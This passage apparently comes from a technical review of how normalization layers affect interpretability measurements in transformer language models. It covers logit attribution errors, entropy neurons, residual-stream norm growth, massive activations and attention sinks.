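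A version of the model fine-tuned with its normalization in place had an error of 58 percent. In the version without normalization, nothing nonlinear remains between the final stream and the logits, so the error had to be zero. It was exactly zero, which confirms the calculation but isn't a separate finding about the model.

The full effect here includes only the change in the final scale, because Baroni and colleagues did not let later layers react to the missing head. So the 49 percent is the error in the simplest use of a fixed scale, which is to measure only what a head adds directly to the output.

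Two features of the measurement may make the error larger than it would be elsewhere. First, it subtracts a head's whole output. This is zero ablation, which in some heads changes the scale far more than replacing the output with a typical one. Second, the formula Baroni and colleagues give does not center the logits. Suppose the average logit is −50 and the correct token's is −35. With a ratio of 1.02 and no other change, they become −51 and −35.7. The correct token's logit falls by 0.7 but rises by 0.3 relative to the average. If they used uncentered logits, part of their error is a shift shared by every token, which does not affect the model's predictions.

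Still, the figure suggests that one can't ignore the scale when measuring individual heads. A change of a few percent, though small for the whole residual stream, is not small compared with one head's share of the logit.

### Differences between logits

Many interpretability studies measure the difference between two logits, such as those of Mary and John, instead of one logit. The formula is the same with the difference in place of the logit. Because a difference is often much smaller, so is the error. Here is the earlier example again, with a ratio of 1.02 and a head that contributes 0.5 to whatever the researcher measures:

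| Quantity measured | Expected change at fixed scale | Actual change | Share hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| A logit of 15 | −0.50 | −0.21 | 58% |
| A difference of 10 | −0.50 | −0.31 | 38% |
| A difference of 4 | −0.50 | −0.43 | 14% |
| A difference of 1 | −0.50 | −0.49 | 2% |

The error nearly disappears when the two answers have similar logits, but Rushing and Nanda point out that two logits can be 10 or more apart, and the error is then still substantial.

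Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured this on sentences of the Mary-and-John kind. They removed heads that retrieve the correct name from the text, and split the resulting change exactly into parts. Some of the lost contribution reached the output as damage. Other heads and MLPs made up for some of it, including heads that normally hold back the predicted name and now held it back less. What remained came from the final normalization. For six Pythia models, with similar amounts of damage and 2,000 prompts, the averages were:

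| Model | Contribution removed (logits) | Restored by the change in scale (logits) | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.797 | 0.120 | 15% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.795 | 0.045 | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756 | 0.028 | 4% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.888 | 0.065 | 7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.829 | 0.009 | 1% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.851 | 0.049 | 6% |

These shares are much lower than 49 percent, even though the interventions remove heads by setting their outputs to zero. The two names' logits were about 4 to 5 apart in the undamaged models, so the scale must have fallen by roughly 0.3 to 3 percent, similar to the change in the worked example. The change in Pythia-410M would shift a logit of 15 by about 0.4, more than three times as much as it shifted the difference between the names.

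Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues removed increasing numbers of retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL and found that the normalization term never exceeded 0.21 logits. With ten heads removed, the model compensated for 0.97 logits in total. Other components accounted for 0.83 of that, leaving about 0.14 for the change in scale. Beyond about 140 heads, the term became slightly negative, so the change in scale added to the damage.

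*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether heads that seem to step in as backups only look that way because of the scale. It removes the heads in GPT-2 Small that normally supply the name, then tries to identify the backup heads. Its score is the chance that a real backup head ranks above a head that isn't one. The score was 0.941 with normalization working as usual and 0.983 with every scale frozen at its original value. The changing scale had made the other heads appear to grow in importance too, which made the real backups harder to identify. If rescaling had created the apparent backups, freezing the scales would have lowered the score.

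### Swapping an activation instead of deleting it

The scale falls after a deletion because the stream has lost a component that pointed in the stream's own direction. The scale is less likely to fall when a researcher replaces an activation with one that is just as large. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested such swaps in models that judge statements as true or false. They moved the activations of one or two neurons that account for much of the verdict toward their values on a matching statement with the opposite answer.

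The final scale was recorded on 50 pairs of statements for Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. After an ordinary swap, S/S′ was between 0.99 and 1.08. Pushing the activation up to four times as far widened the range to 0.89–1.16, so the scale sometimes rose considerably.

This follows from the length formula. A small push that points partly against the stream shortens it, but the squared term grows faster than the linear one, so a large enough push lengthens it.

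Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much of the later neurons' response the change in scale could explain. For one prominent neuron in each of the three models, it explained at most 4.5 percent, and in half of the cases they checked it would have moved the neuron's contribution in the wrong direction. Some neurons also went from opposing the verdict to supporting it, which the change in scale can't cause because it only multiplies a contribution by a positive ratio. But they warn that these results do not carry over to deletion, where they would still freeze the scale as a control.

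### Effects that pass through many layers

Attribution patching gives a different result. Nanda had suspected that normalization made the method's gradient-based estimates inaccurate for the residual stream, so models without normalization were a natural way to test this.

Baroni and colleagues ran the test on two versions of GPT-2 Small, one without normalization and a fine-tuned control that kept it. They used 480 prompts of the Mary-and-John kind and patched the residual stream before each layer, where the estimates were known to be poor. For each layer, they summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the unnormalized model's total from the control's. A positive difference would mean that removing normalization had reduced the error.

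The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. The estimates were slightly worse without normalization, but the difference was well within the variation between layers. This surprised Baroni and colleagues, who concluded that other nonlinearities probably cause the errors.

Attention's softmax is one possible source of error in gradient estimates. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* describes a head that gives weights of about 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three tokens with values 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If the score of either of the first two tokens drops, the softmax moves its weight to the other, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The gradient with respect to each score is therefore close to zero. But a patch that lowers both scores far enough moves the weight to the third token, and the output falls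 to 0. A gradient estimate would miss this drop with or without normalization.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show more generally that the error arises mostly after the patched component. If a patch changes an activation by δ, the main part of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to that activation, so this part quadruples when δ doubles. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimate with the neuron's own curvature left errors of more than 750 percent, whereas a correction based on H reduced the error by up to 82 percent in Llama-3.1-8B.

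Zhang and Wang count LayerNorm among the mostly linear parts of that path, but they assume this without testing it. Their H includes the curvature of normalization as well as that of the softmax and the MLPs. An undated note, *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, instead names the MLPs and normalization as the main reasons a change to the stream has unpredictable effects in later layers. It argues from the architecture and reports no measurements. The comparison by Baroni and colleagues is better evidence on this point, and it suggests that the nonlinearity comes more from the softmax and the MLPs than from normalization.

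The patching result doesn't contradict the 49 percent. When the heads' contributions were measured, the only nonlinear step between a head's output and the logit was the final normalization, so it caused all of the error. In the patching experiment, at least one complete layer, and usually several, lay between the patched stream and the output, and each layer has a nonlinear softmax and MLP. That experiment also measured differences between logits, which a change in the final scale affects less. The approximations differ too, because an ordinary gradient doesn't hold the scale fixed.

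Normalization could still cause some of the error, even given the patching result. Errors from different sources can cancel, so if normalization made an estimate 0.3 too high and an MLP made it 0.3 too low, removing normalization would make the estimate worse. Fine-tuning may also have changed how nonlinear the remaining components are. Baroni and colleagues tested one small model on one task and found that removing normalization was not enough to make attribution patching accurate in that case.

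## Whether models use the final normalization to set their confidence

Most components change the final normalization's scale only as a side effect of writing something else to the residual stream. A few neurons in the last MLP do little except change this scale, which makes the model more or less confident in its next token. Gurnee and colleagues named these neurons entropy neurons in 2024 and suggested that they regulate confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how they do it.

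### A vector that the output matrix barely reads

A neuron is one entry in an MLP's hidden layer. It has an activation n, which varies from token to token, and a fixed output vector w, and it adds n·w to the stream. Suppose that w points in a direction that the output matrix W maps almost to zero. If x is the centered final stream, σ its scale without the neuron and σ′ its scale with it, the logits become

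W(x + nw)/σ′ ≈ Wx/σ′ = (σ/σ′) · (Wx/σ)

The neuron makes the stream longer, so the final normalization divides by a larger number. This shrinks the part of the stream that the output matrix reads, which scales down every logit by the same factor. The softmax then gives a flatter distribution, as it would at a higher sampling temperature.

For example, take three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 0, and a neuron that writes at a right angle to the rest of the stream:

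| Length of the neuron's vector, relative to the stream | Scale multiplied by | Logits | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 3.58, 1.79, 0 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 2.83, 1.41, 0 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| 1.73 | 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability, and here it is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The first token stays on top in every row, because dividing all the logits by the same number can't change their order. (In a LayerNorm model, the final bias adds fixed amounts to the logits that don't shrink, so the order can change slightly.)

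The table also shows that the neuron has to write a long vector to have much effect. Halving the logits takes a vector 1.73 times as long as the rest of the stream.

### Finding the neurons in GPT-2 Small

Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons in the last layer with long output vectors and little direct influence on the prediction. They measured that influence as the variance of the cosines between a neuron's output vector and the rows of the output matrix, one per vocabulary entry. If the variance is low, the neuron shifts all logits by about the same amount, which barely changes the softmax output.

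Such neurons are odd because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should shrink a neuron's weights if they don't affect the prediction. Katz and Belinkov, who noticed these neurons in 2023, guessed that they add a constant bias to the stream. Stolfo and colleagues suspected that they act through the final normalization.

They tested this on six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen ones, using 25,600 tokens of web text. They set each neuron's activation to its average and measured the effect on the loss, both with the normalization scale allowed to change and with it held fixed. The two effects differed substantially for the entropy neurons but not significantly for the random ones. For some entropy neurons, the fixed-scale effect was only a small fraction of the full effect, so direct logit attribution, which holds the scale fixed, would have missed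 most of it.

The output matrix also shrinks vectors in some directions to almost nothing. A singular value decomposition of the matrix gives 768 perpendicular directions in GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional stream, and the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector along each one. Sorted from largest to smallest, these factors drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to the dozen or so directions after the drop.

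This is surprising because the matrix maps 768 dimensions to 50,257 logits, so it could use all 768. Stolfo and colleagues think dropout during training may be part of the reason. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether they were trained with dropout on the residual stream. The version with dropout had smaller stretching factors, most clearly among the last ten or so. But this doesn't show that entropy neurons need dropout.

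### Other models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. All of them have last-layer neurons that write mainly to directions the output matrix maps close to zero. LLaMA2 and Gemma use RMSNorm, but the mechanism is the same because it depends only on the division.

The change in the normalization's scale accounts for about 80 percent of these neurons' effect on the loss in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, where most of the effect comes from changing individual logits directly. These percentages are shares of each neuron's own effect, so a neuron with a high share may still matter little to the model.

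Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B and GPT-2. They selected neurons by low logit variance and by how much of the output vector lies in the nearly ignored directions. At most about 2 in 1,000 last-layer neurons were selected. The selected neurons have shorter output vectors than the others in Llama-3-8B, but not in GPT-2. A neuron with a short output vector can still lengthen the residual stream if its activation is large, but Tighidet and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect depends on the scale.

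A change of scale can't easily explain one of their results. They gave the models prompts such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of" and checked whether the model copied the false statement or answered from what it had learned in training. Setting the entropy neurons to their average activation made the model switch between these two answers, or give neither, on 0.1 to 1 percent of prompts. The models always output their most likely token. A last-layer neuron can affect the next token only through the logits at its own position, and dividing those logits by a common number doesn't change which token is most likely. So these neurons must also change some logits relative to others, though the effect is small. In Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B, it wasn't clearly larger than the effect of random sets of neurons, since 7 to 9 percent of the random sets had as large an effect.

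### Right and wrong predictions

Lower confidence makes the loss worse when the model is right and better when it is wrong. Here is the loss for the three tokens from before, with the original logits and with halved ones:

| Correct token | Loss with logits 4, 2, 0 | Loss with logits 2, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Second | 2.14 | 1.41 |
| Third | 4.14 | 2.41 |

Halving the logits raises the loss by 0.26 when the first token is correct and lowers it by 1.74 when the third is correct. If the second token is never correct, halving lowers the average loss when the third is correct more than about 13 percent of the time.

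Stolfo and colleagues found this pattern for neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. They compared the normal model with one in which they reset the neuron's activation to its average whenever it rose above that average. The normal model had slightly higher loss on tokens it predicted correctly, but its loss rose less on tokens where it was confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly expects "otherapy" to follow the fragment "Mes", and the neuron's activation reduces the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B has a similar effect.

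### Repeated text

Repeated text is a good place to look for this, because a model that has seen a passage once can predict its second occurrence with great confidence. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on many 200-token sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. As expected, loss and entropy fell sharply in the second half. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially.

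They then held each neuron at its average from the first half during the second half. For neuron 2378, this cut the entropy by up to 70 percent, so the neuron normally keeps the model from becoming nearly certain. Holding two of the other entropy neurons at their averages instead raised the entropy slightly.

The 70 percent figure comes from an artificial setting in which entropy is already low. In ordinary web text that repeated a sequence of six tokens, the same intervention lowered entropy by up to 20 percent. Neuron 2870, which also raises entropy, is active mainly on the first few tokens of a repetition. Higher entropy is reasonable there, since after "Mr. Smith" a second "Mr." may introduce someone else.

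The signal comes from induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and continue it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the most important of these heads to attend only to the first token, neuron 2378's average activation fell from about 9 to about 4. Doing the same to two more induction heads brought it close to its level in non-repeated text. But when they replaced the main head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation stayed at about 8. This suggests the neuron responds mostly to repetition, whichever tokens are repeated. The head's direct input to the neuron is too weak to explain its effect, so other components, perhaps the MLPs in between, probably pass the signal on.

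*INTRYGUE* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) reports a similar connection when models answer questions from a text in the prompt. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the activity of entropy neurons in all three models tested. Removing 30 entropy neurons lowered the entropy of the answers, while removing 50 random neurons from the same layer had almost no effect. Removing the induction heads raised entropy, so they still make the model more confident overall, though the entropy neurons apparently offset part of that gain.

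A correct answer copied from the supplied text can look more uncertain than it should, which is a problem for people who use entropy to detect invented answers. Kuleshova and colleagues therefore reduce the entropy score when the induction heads are active. They did not hold the scale fixed in any of these tests, so their results support the link between these neurons and entropy but don't show that normalization plays a role in it.

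### Models without normalization

If entropy neurons work by changing the final scale, they should have no effect in a model that doesn't compute one. Baroni and colleagues tested this with their versions of GPT-2 Medium. The same three neurons ranked highest in the original model, in a fine-tuned control that kept LayerNorm, and in the version without it. Fine-tuning barely changed their weights. Setting these neurons to their average activation changed the loss in the original and, to a lesser degree, in the control, but not in the model without normalization. In GPT-2, their effect therefore depends almost entirely on the final scale.

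The model without normalization was also more confident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 in the original, which is roughly the difference between an even choice among 13 tokens and one among 17. The added confidence was not justified, since the expected calibration error (the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy) rose by about 80 percent, from 0.019 to 0.034. The preprint prints the original model's error as 0.0019, but this is almost certainly a misprint for 0.019, because the 95 percent interval it gives is 0.018 to 0.020.

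The disabled neurons seem too weak to explain all of this. In the original GPT-2 Medium, setting the three strongest entropy neurons to their averages lowered entropy by just over 3 percent, whereas the model without normalization had 11.5 percent less entropy than the original. Those three therefore account for about a quarter of the difference, though weaker ones may add to that.

The results were different for GPT-2 Small. Removing the top three neurons from the fine-tuned control lowered its entropy to about 2.785, matching the model without normalization. But their losses still differed by about 0.06, so the two models also differed in some other way. Baroni and colleagues conclude that disabled entropy neurons are not the only cause of the overconfidence. They suggest that without normalization, attention layers and MLPs receive inputs that vary more in size, which may make them worse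 at representing uncertainty.

Fine-tuning itself can also make a model more confident. In GPT-2 XL, it lowered average entropy from 2.396 to 2.358 in the control, which kept LayerNorm, but only to 2.381 in the model that had LayerNorm removed. Calibration error was 0.022 in both the original model and the control, and 0.025 in the model without LayerNorm. Baroni and colleagues also report that removing the top three entropy neurons from the original GPT-2 XL moved its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. The clear increase in confidence in GPT-2 Medium therefore does not generalize, even within the GPT-2 family.

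### An anchor for the size of the logits

The final normalization also affects confidence during training, whether or not a model has entropy neurons. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) analyzes the gradient of the loss with respect to the final vector h, focusing on its component along h. Only that component can change the length of h to first order in a small training step.

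With a final normalization, that component is zero, because the logits don't depend on the length of h. Training therefore can't reduce the loss by making h longer.

Without it, the logits are proportional to the length of h. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that if the correct token is already ahead, the component along h is negative, so a training step makes h longer. More precisely, if p is the probability of the correct token and m is its lead over the next-highest logit, then

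(gradient with respect to h) · h ≤ −(1 − p) m

With logits of 4, 2 and 0 and the first token correct, the left side is −0.30 and the right side is −0.27. Doubling the logits to 8, 4 and 0 reduces the loss from 0.14 to 0.02, although the model has learned nothing new about which token comes next. Kanavalau and colleagues call this tendency logit chasing.

The proposition doesn't cover tokens that the model gets wrong. If the third token were the correct one in the same example, the left side would be +3.70, and the training step would shorten h. Whether the logits grow overall depends on the balance between the two cases. For text that is truly unpredictable, they should stop growing once the probabilities match the actual frequencies, but nothing stops the growth on tokens that are always predictable. Kanavalau and colleagues saw logits grow rapidly when they trained small models on children's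 stories and phased out the final normalization.

They replaced the missing anchor with an extra term in the loss:

λ (s − s\*)²

Here s is the scale of the final vector, s\* is the target scale and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target is a running average of the scale, recorded while normalization is still fully active and then frozen. The penalty shortens vectors that are too long and lengthens those that are too short. With this term, the logits grew much less. Gradient sizes throughout the network, which had differed between models with and without a final normalization, also became similar.

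Baroni and colleagues also used a penalty, but it compares each token's scale with the current average over most of the other tokens. The penalty is zero whether every token has a scale of 10 or every token has a scale of 100, so it keeps the scales similar without limiting how large they all become. This may have contributed to their models' overconfidence, though nobody has tested that. Kanavalau and colleagues compare losses rather than calibration on GPT-2, and the models they trained from scratch had at most 30 million parameters.

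A final normalization also caps confidence. The normalized vector has length √d before gain and bias, so apart from a fixed contribution from the bias, the difference between two logits can't exceed √d times the distance between the two tokens' rows of the output matrix (with the gain folded in). Without normalization, there is no such cap. On three samples of text, the version of GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had losses of up to 5 million on single tokens, because it assigned essentially all the probability to some other token. The problem began at characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations that the fine-tuning data did not contain. It may have started in an earlier layer, but a final normalization would have bounded the loss.

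Even with the final normalization, training can make a model more confident by increasing the gain or the output weights. But these are the same for every token, so to be more confident in one prediction than another, the model has to change the direction of the final vector. An entropy neuron, for example, lowers confidence by putting more of the vector's fixed length into directions that have almost no effect on the logits.

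### Confidence from other sources

Models can also regulate confidence without changing the scale. Stolfo and colleagues describe a second group of last-layer neurons, called token frequency neurons, that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. This moves the prediction toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens in text. Those frequencies are the best possible prediction without any information about the next token, and Pythia-410M's predictions move closer to them as the model becomes less certain.

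In Pythia-410M, token frequency neurons shift the prediction toward or away from these frequencies about as much as some entropy neurons do. In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons shift it much more than the token frequency neurons do. Stolfo and colleagues studied only these two groups of neurons and expect models to have other ways of regulating confidence.

A component that strongly promotes one token also makes the model more confident, by raising that token's logit, though it wouldn't usually be called a confidence mechanism. Entropy neurons adjust the result afterward. Their effect is large on repeated text in GPT-2 Small, but on general text the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium change entropy by only about 3 percent. They are good evidence that a trained model can use the final normalization in its computation, but they only weakly support the claim that much of its confidence depends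 on it.

Entropy neurons also don't seem to explain why chat models differ in confidence from the base models they were trained from. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares the ten strongest entropy neurons before and after this further training. The two sets overlap heavily, and the shared neurons have similar weight norms and logit variances, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons can't account for the difference. However, this comparison covers only weights. A neuron could activate more often or more strongly after the further training, which would change the model's confidence even if the neuron's output vector stayed the same.

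## How normalization interacts with norm growth and outliers

Entropy neurons change only the scale of the last normalization. In earlier layers, the scale changes far more, because the residual stream's norm grows with depth and because, on some tokens, a few coordinates reach values hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. Both changes affect the input to each sublayer, since normalization scales each part of the stream relative to the size of the whole.

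### Growth from layer to layer

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the norm of the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 XL and several other models. In GPT-2 XL, the norm grows by about 4.5 percent per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, a nearly fivefold increase. These figures are averages that exclude the first position, where the norm changes differently across layers.

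As the stream grows, everything already in it makes up a smaller share. If a head in layer 5 writes a vector a tenth as long as the stream, and no later layer adds to it, that vector is about a fiftieth as long as the stream by layer 41.

Heimersheim and Turner favor the explanation that normalization makes old information easier to outgrow than to cancel. To cancel a vector v, a sublayer has to write −v. But it receives v/σ, so it would have to multiply by −σ, and normalization has removed σ from its input. If its weights multiply by −10, it cancels v exactly only on tokens where σ is 10. Where σ is 8, it writes −1.25v and overshoots by a quarter. Where σ is 12.5, it writes −0.8v, and a fifth of v remains. A sublayer doesn't need σ to write new information at a larger size.

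At least part of the growth is built into the weights. The matrices that carry attention's values to the residual stream grow with depth at about the same rate as attention's output. Heimersheim and Turner also fed random normalized vectors into the MLP at every layer. Between layers 30 and 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as on real text, but the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons as real inputs did and produced much larger outputs.

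They also found that sublayer outputs orthogonal to the stream would be too short to explain its growth. By the length formula, an orthogonal output must be 30 percent as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5 percent, while an aligned output only has to be 4.5 percent as long. The outputs must therefore point partly along the stream, which contradicts the near-linear view's assumption that components point in unrelated directions.

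Commenters on the post questioned the explanation more than the measurements. One pointed out that the data show how the stream grows, while the cancellation argument concerns why it grows, and the authors agreed that they had only a guess about the cause. Another thought exponential growth was natural in any system that repeatedly applies similar steps, for roughly the same reason that gradients vanish or explode. The authors doubted this because pre-norm models avoid vanishing gradients. A third suggested that training mostly changes the last layers, but conceded that the curve from a supporting simulation was not exponential.

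Some of the growth may escape weight decay, because many training recipes exempt the normalization gain, and Heimersheim and Turner folded the gain into the weights before measuring them. Growth despite weight decay therefore doesn't necessarily show that the growth is useful. In some models, including several from the Pythia family, the stream's norm also shrinks near the end, which should be hard if sublayers can't cancel what is already there. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that a model may sometimes be able to predict the scale.

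### How one large coordinate mutes the rest

With every gain at 1, RMSNorm turns (1000, 1, −1, 2) into about (2, 0.002, −0.002, 0.004) and (1000, −3, 2, 1) into about (2, −0.006, 0.004, 0.002). The last three coordinates of the inputs have little in common, but the outputs are nearly the same. Extreme values like the 1000 here, when they occur in a few coordinates of a few tokens, are called massive activations.

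A smaller outlier works more like a volume control. Here is what RMSNorm does to the coordinates (1, −1, 2) as a fourth coordinate grows:

| Fourth coordinate | The other three after RMSNorm | Size compared with no outlier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.816, −0.816, 1.633) | 100% |
| 2 | (0.632, −0.632, 1.265) | 77% |
| 5 | (0.359, −0.359, 0.718) | 44% |
| 20 | (0.099, −0.099, 0.199) | 12% |

If the gain on the fourth coordinate is close to zero, the next sublayer receives almost none of the outlier, but the other coordinates are still smaller because of it. Entropy neurons work the same way, except that the output matrix, rather than the gain, suppresses what they add.

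An outlier also makes the scale insensitive to the rest of the vector. In (1000, 1, −1, 2), doubling the last three coordinates raises the scale by less than a thousandth of a percent. On such a token, freezing the scale is almost exact for every component except those that write the outlier. For those components, it leaves out their main effect, which is to change the scale.

Researchers first studied these outliers in BERT and similar models. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues reported that disabling the LayerNorm gains and biases at a few fixed coordinates, fewer than one in a million of a model's weights, badly damaged its performance. A year later, Puccetti and colleagues linked the outliers to how often tokens occur in the training text, and to attention patterns that focus on special tokens such as separators. BERT is a post-norm model, so its gains and biases act on the residual stream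 itself. In a pre-norm model they affect only the copy that a sublayer receives, so the outliers must have another source.

### From massive activations to attention sinks

Attention weights sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. It often attends to the first token, which is then called an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98 percent of heads. Sink tokens tend to have short value vectors, so a head that attends to one adds little to the residual stream.

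*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations lead to sinks in the Llama and Qwen models. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP in the second of 32 layers writes the extreme values in a single step. Later sublayers typically add amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller to the same coordinates, so the values persist until the MLP in layer 31 writes nearly the same values with the opposite sign.

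Normalization is supposed to make this kind of cancellation hard, but the first token's vector is predictable. The token can attend only to itself, so its vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text, and the massive activation makes the vector's scale nearly the same whatever the token is. Heimersheim and Turner had already suggested that a model could cancel what is at the first position for this reason.

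A single MLP can produce such large values because of its activation function. These models use SwiGLU, which multiplies two linear functions of the input together. In the coordinates that become extreme, both functions depend mainly on the same direction s, so the output is approximately

λ (s · h)² = λ d cos²θ

where h is the normalized input, θ is its angle to s, and λ is a constant that is very large for these few coordinates. The second form follows from h's length of √d. In Llama 2 7B, d is 4,096, so (s · h)² averages 1 for a random direction and reaches 4,096 when h points exactly along s. All the affected coordinates have nearly the same s, which explains why they become extreme together and in nearly fixed proportions.

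The first token ends up along s because early attention layers apply the same linear map to it in every prompt. In the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested, between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first, but they rarely did so in other positions. Most of the exceptions were characters that rarely appeared in training. Periods and newlines can also produce massive activations because, like the first token, they attend mainly to themselves in the early layers.

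Normalization then does more than rescale these tokens, because the division erases most of the differences between them and leaves nearly identical inputs, with cosine similarities close to 1. A head's key for such a token combines only a few rows of the head's key matrix and barely changes between prompts. The head can therefore learn queries that score highly with this key, whatever the text is about. Sun and colleagues call massive activations implicit parameters because, together with normalization, they give later layers a nearly constant input.

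### Sinks without massive activations

To test whether sinks need massive activations, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave, on average, more than 30 percent of its attention to any one token in the first half of a 64-token text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

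| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each sublayer's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Extra RMSNorm on outputs, input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |

The extra RMSNorm limits how much a sublayer can add. At this model's width of 4,096, the RMSNorm's output has length 64 before the gain, so a sublayer can't easily add values in the thousands. Sinks remained almost as common as before. They were even more common, at 61 percent of heads, in a model that replaced normalization with a coordinate-wise tanh and had no activation above 153.

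Sun and colleagues conclude from the last row that these outliers serve mainly to influence queries and keys. That fits their account of sinks, but the evidence is indirect, because removing the other input normalizations also changed the inputs to the value projections and the MLPs.

The type of MLP mattered less. Massive activations and sinks also appeared with GELU in place of SwiGLU, with a single linear layer in place of each MLP, and with attention layers only. In the last two designs the largest activations stayed below 700, because they built up gradually over many layers.

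Sinks can also mostly disappear while the activations grow. When the training loss counted only positions from 1,024 onward, the share of heads with a sink fell to 13 percent and the largest activation rose to 38,470, with perplexity unchanged at 10.1. Sun and colleagues infer that sinks mainly help a head ignore distant text when only nearby words matter. But the test texts were only 64 tokens long, and this model's training loss never counted predictions made from so little context, so the test itself may explain part of the drop in sinks.

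Gating attention sharply reduced both attention sinks and large activations. In one version, the model multiplied each head's output by a learned number that depended on the current token. Only 6.4 percent of heads then had a sink, the largest activation was 186, and perplexity stayed at 10.1. With gates that didn't depend on the input, more than 41 percent of heads still had sinks. This suggests that sinks reduce a head's output on particular inputs, and are much less necessary when the architecture provides another way to do so.

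Baroni and colleagues found a similar result in GPT-2 Medium without training from scratch. When they removed normalization, the first token's vector was no longer extremely long, but the share of heads with a sink fell only from 55.3 to 45.3 percent. The shorter vector is expected, because the penalty they used to keep scales similar also applied to the first token. With a constant divisor, a huge vector would also have stayed huge at the input to every sublayer. Most sinks remained, so the heads must have had another way to identify the first token, perhaps its position embedding.

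### Clipping and gating the outliers

Some outliers appear on nearly every token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports one at coordinate 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B. The coordinate has a massive activation on the first token, where it exceeds 1,000, and it is also an outlier dimension because it is consistently large on most other tokens. GPT-OSS, whose attention has learned sinks built in, has no massive activations but still has outlier dimensions, so creating sinks can't be their only purpose.

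Qiu and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions serve to rescale the other coordinates, as in the volume-control example. One piece of evidence is that the RMSNorm gain can be as low as 0.006 on outlier dimensions, compared with an average near 1. An outlier that is 2 after the division would reach the next sublayer as 0.012, so a very large coordinate affects the division but contributes almost nothing to the sublayer's input.

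This pattern is what we would expect if the outlier controlled the scale of the other components, but it doesn't show that the scale varies between tokens. If the outlier made up the same share of every token's vector, it would multiply the other components by a constant, which ordinary weights could do just as well. Qiu and colleagues prove that a larger share lowers the upper limit on the length of the output vector, but they don't measure how much the share varies between tokens.

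Their experiments test the idea more directly. They trained 2-billion-parameter models on 120 billion tokens and either capped the values in the residual stream or gave the model another way to rescale:

| Model | Change | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | none | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Standard attention | values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Standard attention | values capped at 100 | – | training diverged |
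| Gated attention | none | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention | values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention | learned multipliers before RMSNorm | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention | learned gate after RMSNorm | 430 | 1.951 |

With standard attention, capping the values at 100 made training diverge. With gated attention, which greatly reduces sinks and massive activations, even a cap of 10 made the result only 0.003 worse, so capping the outlier dimensions that remain does little harm. Training with standard attention therefore seems to diverge because the cap removes massive activations that attention heads still rely on to form sinks.

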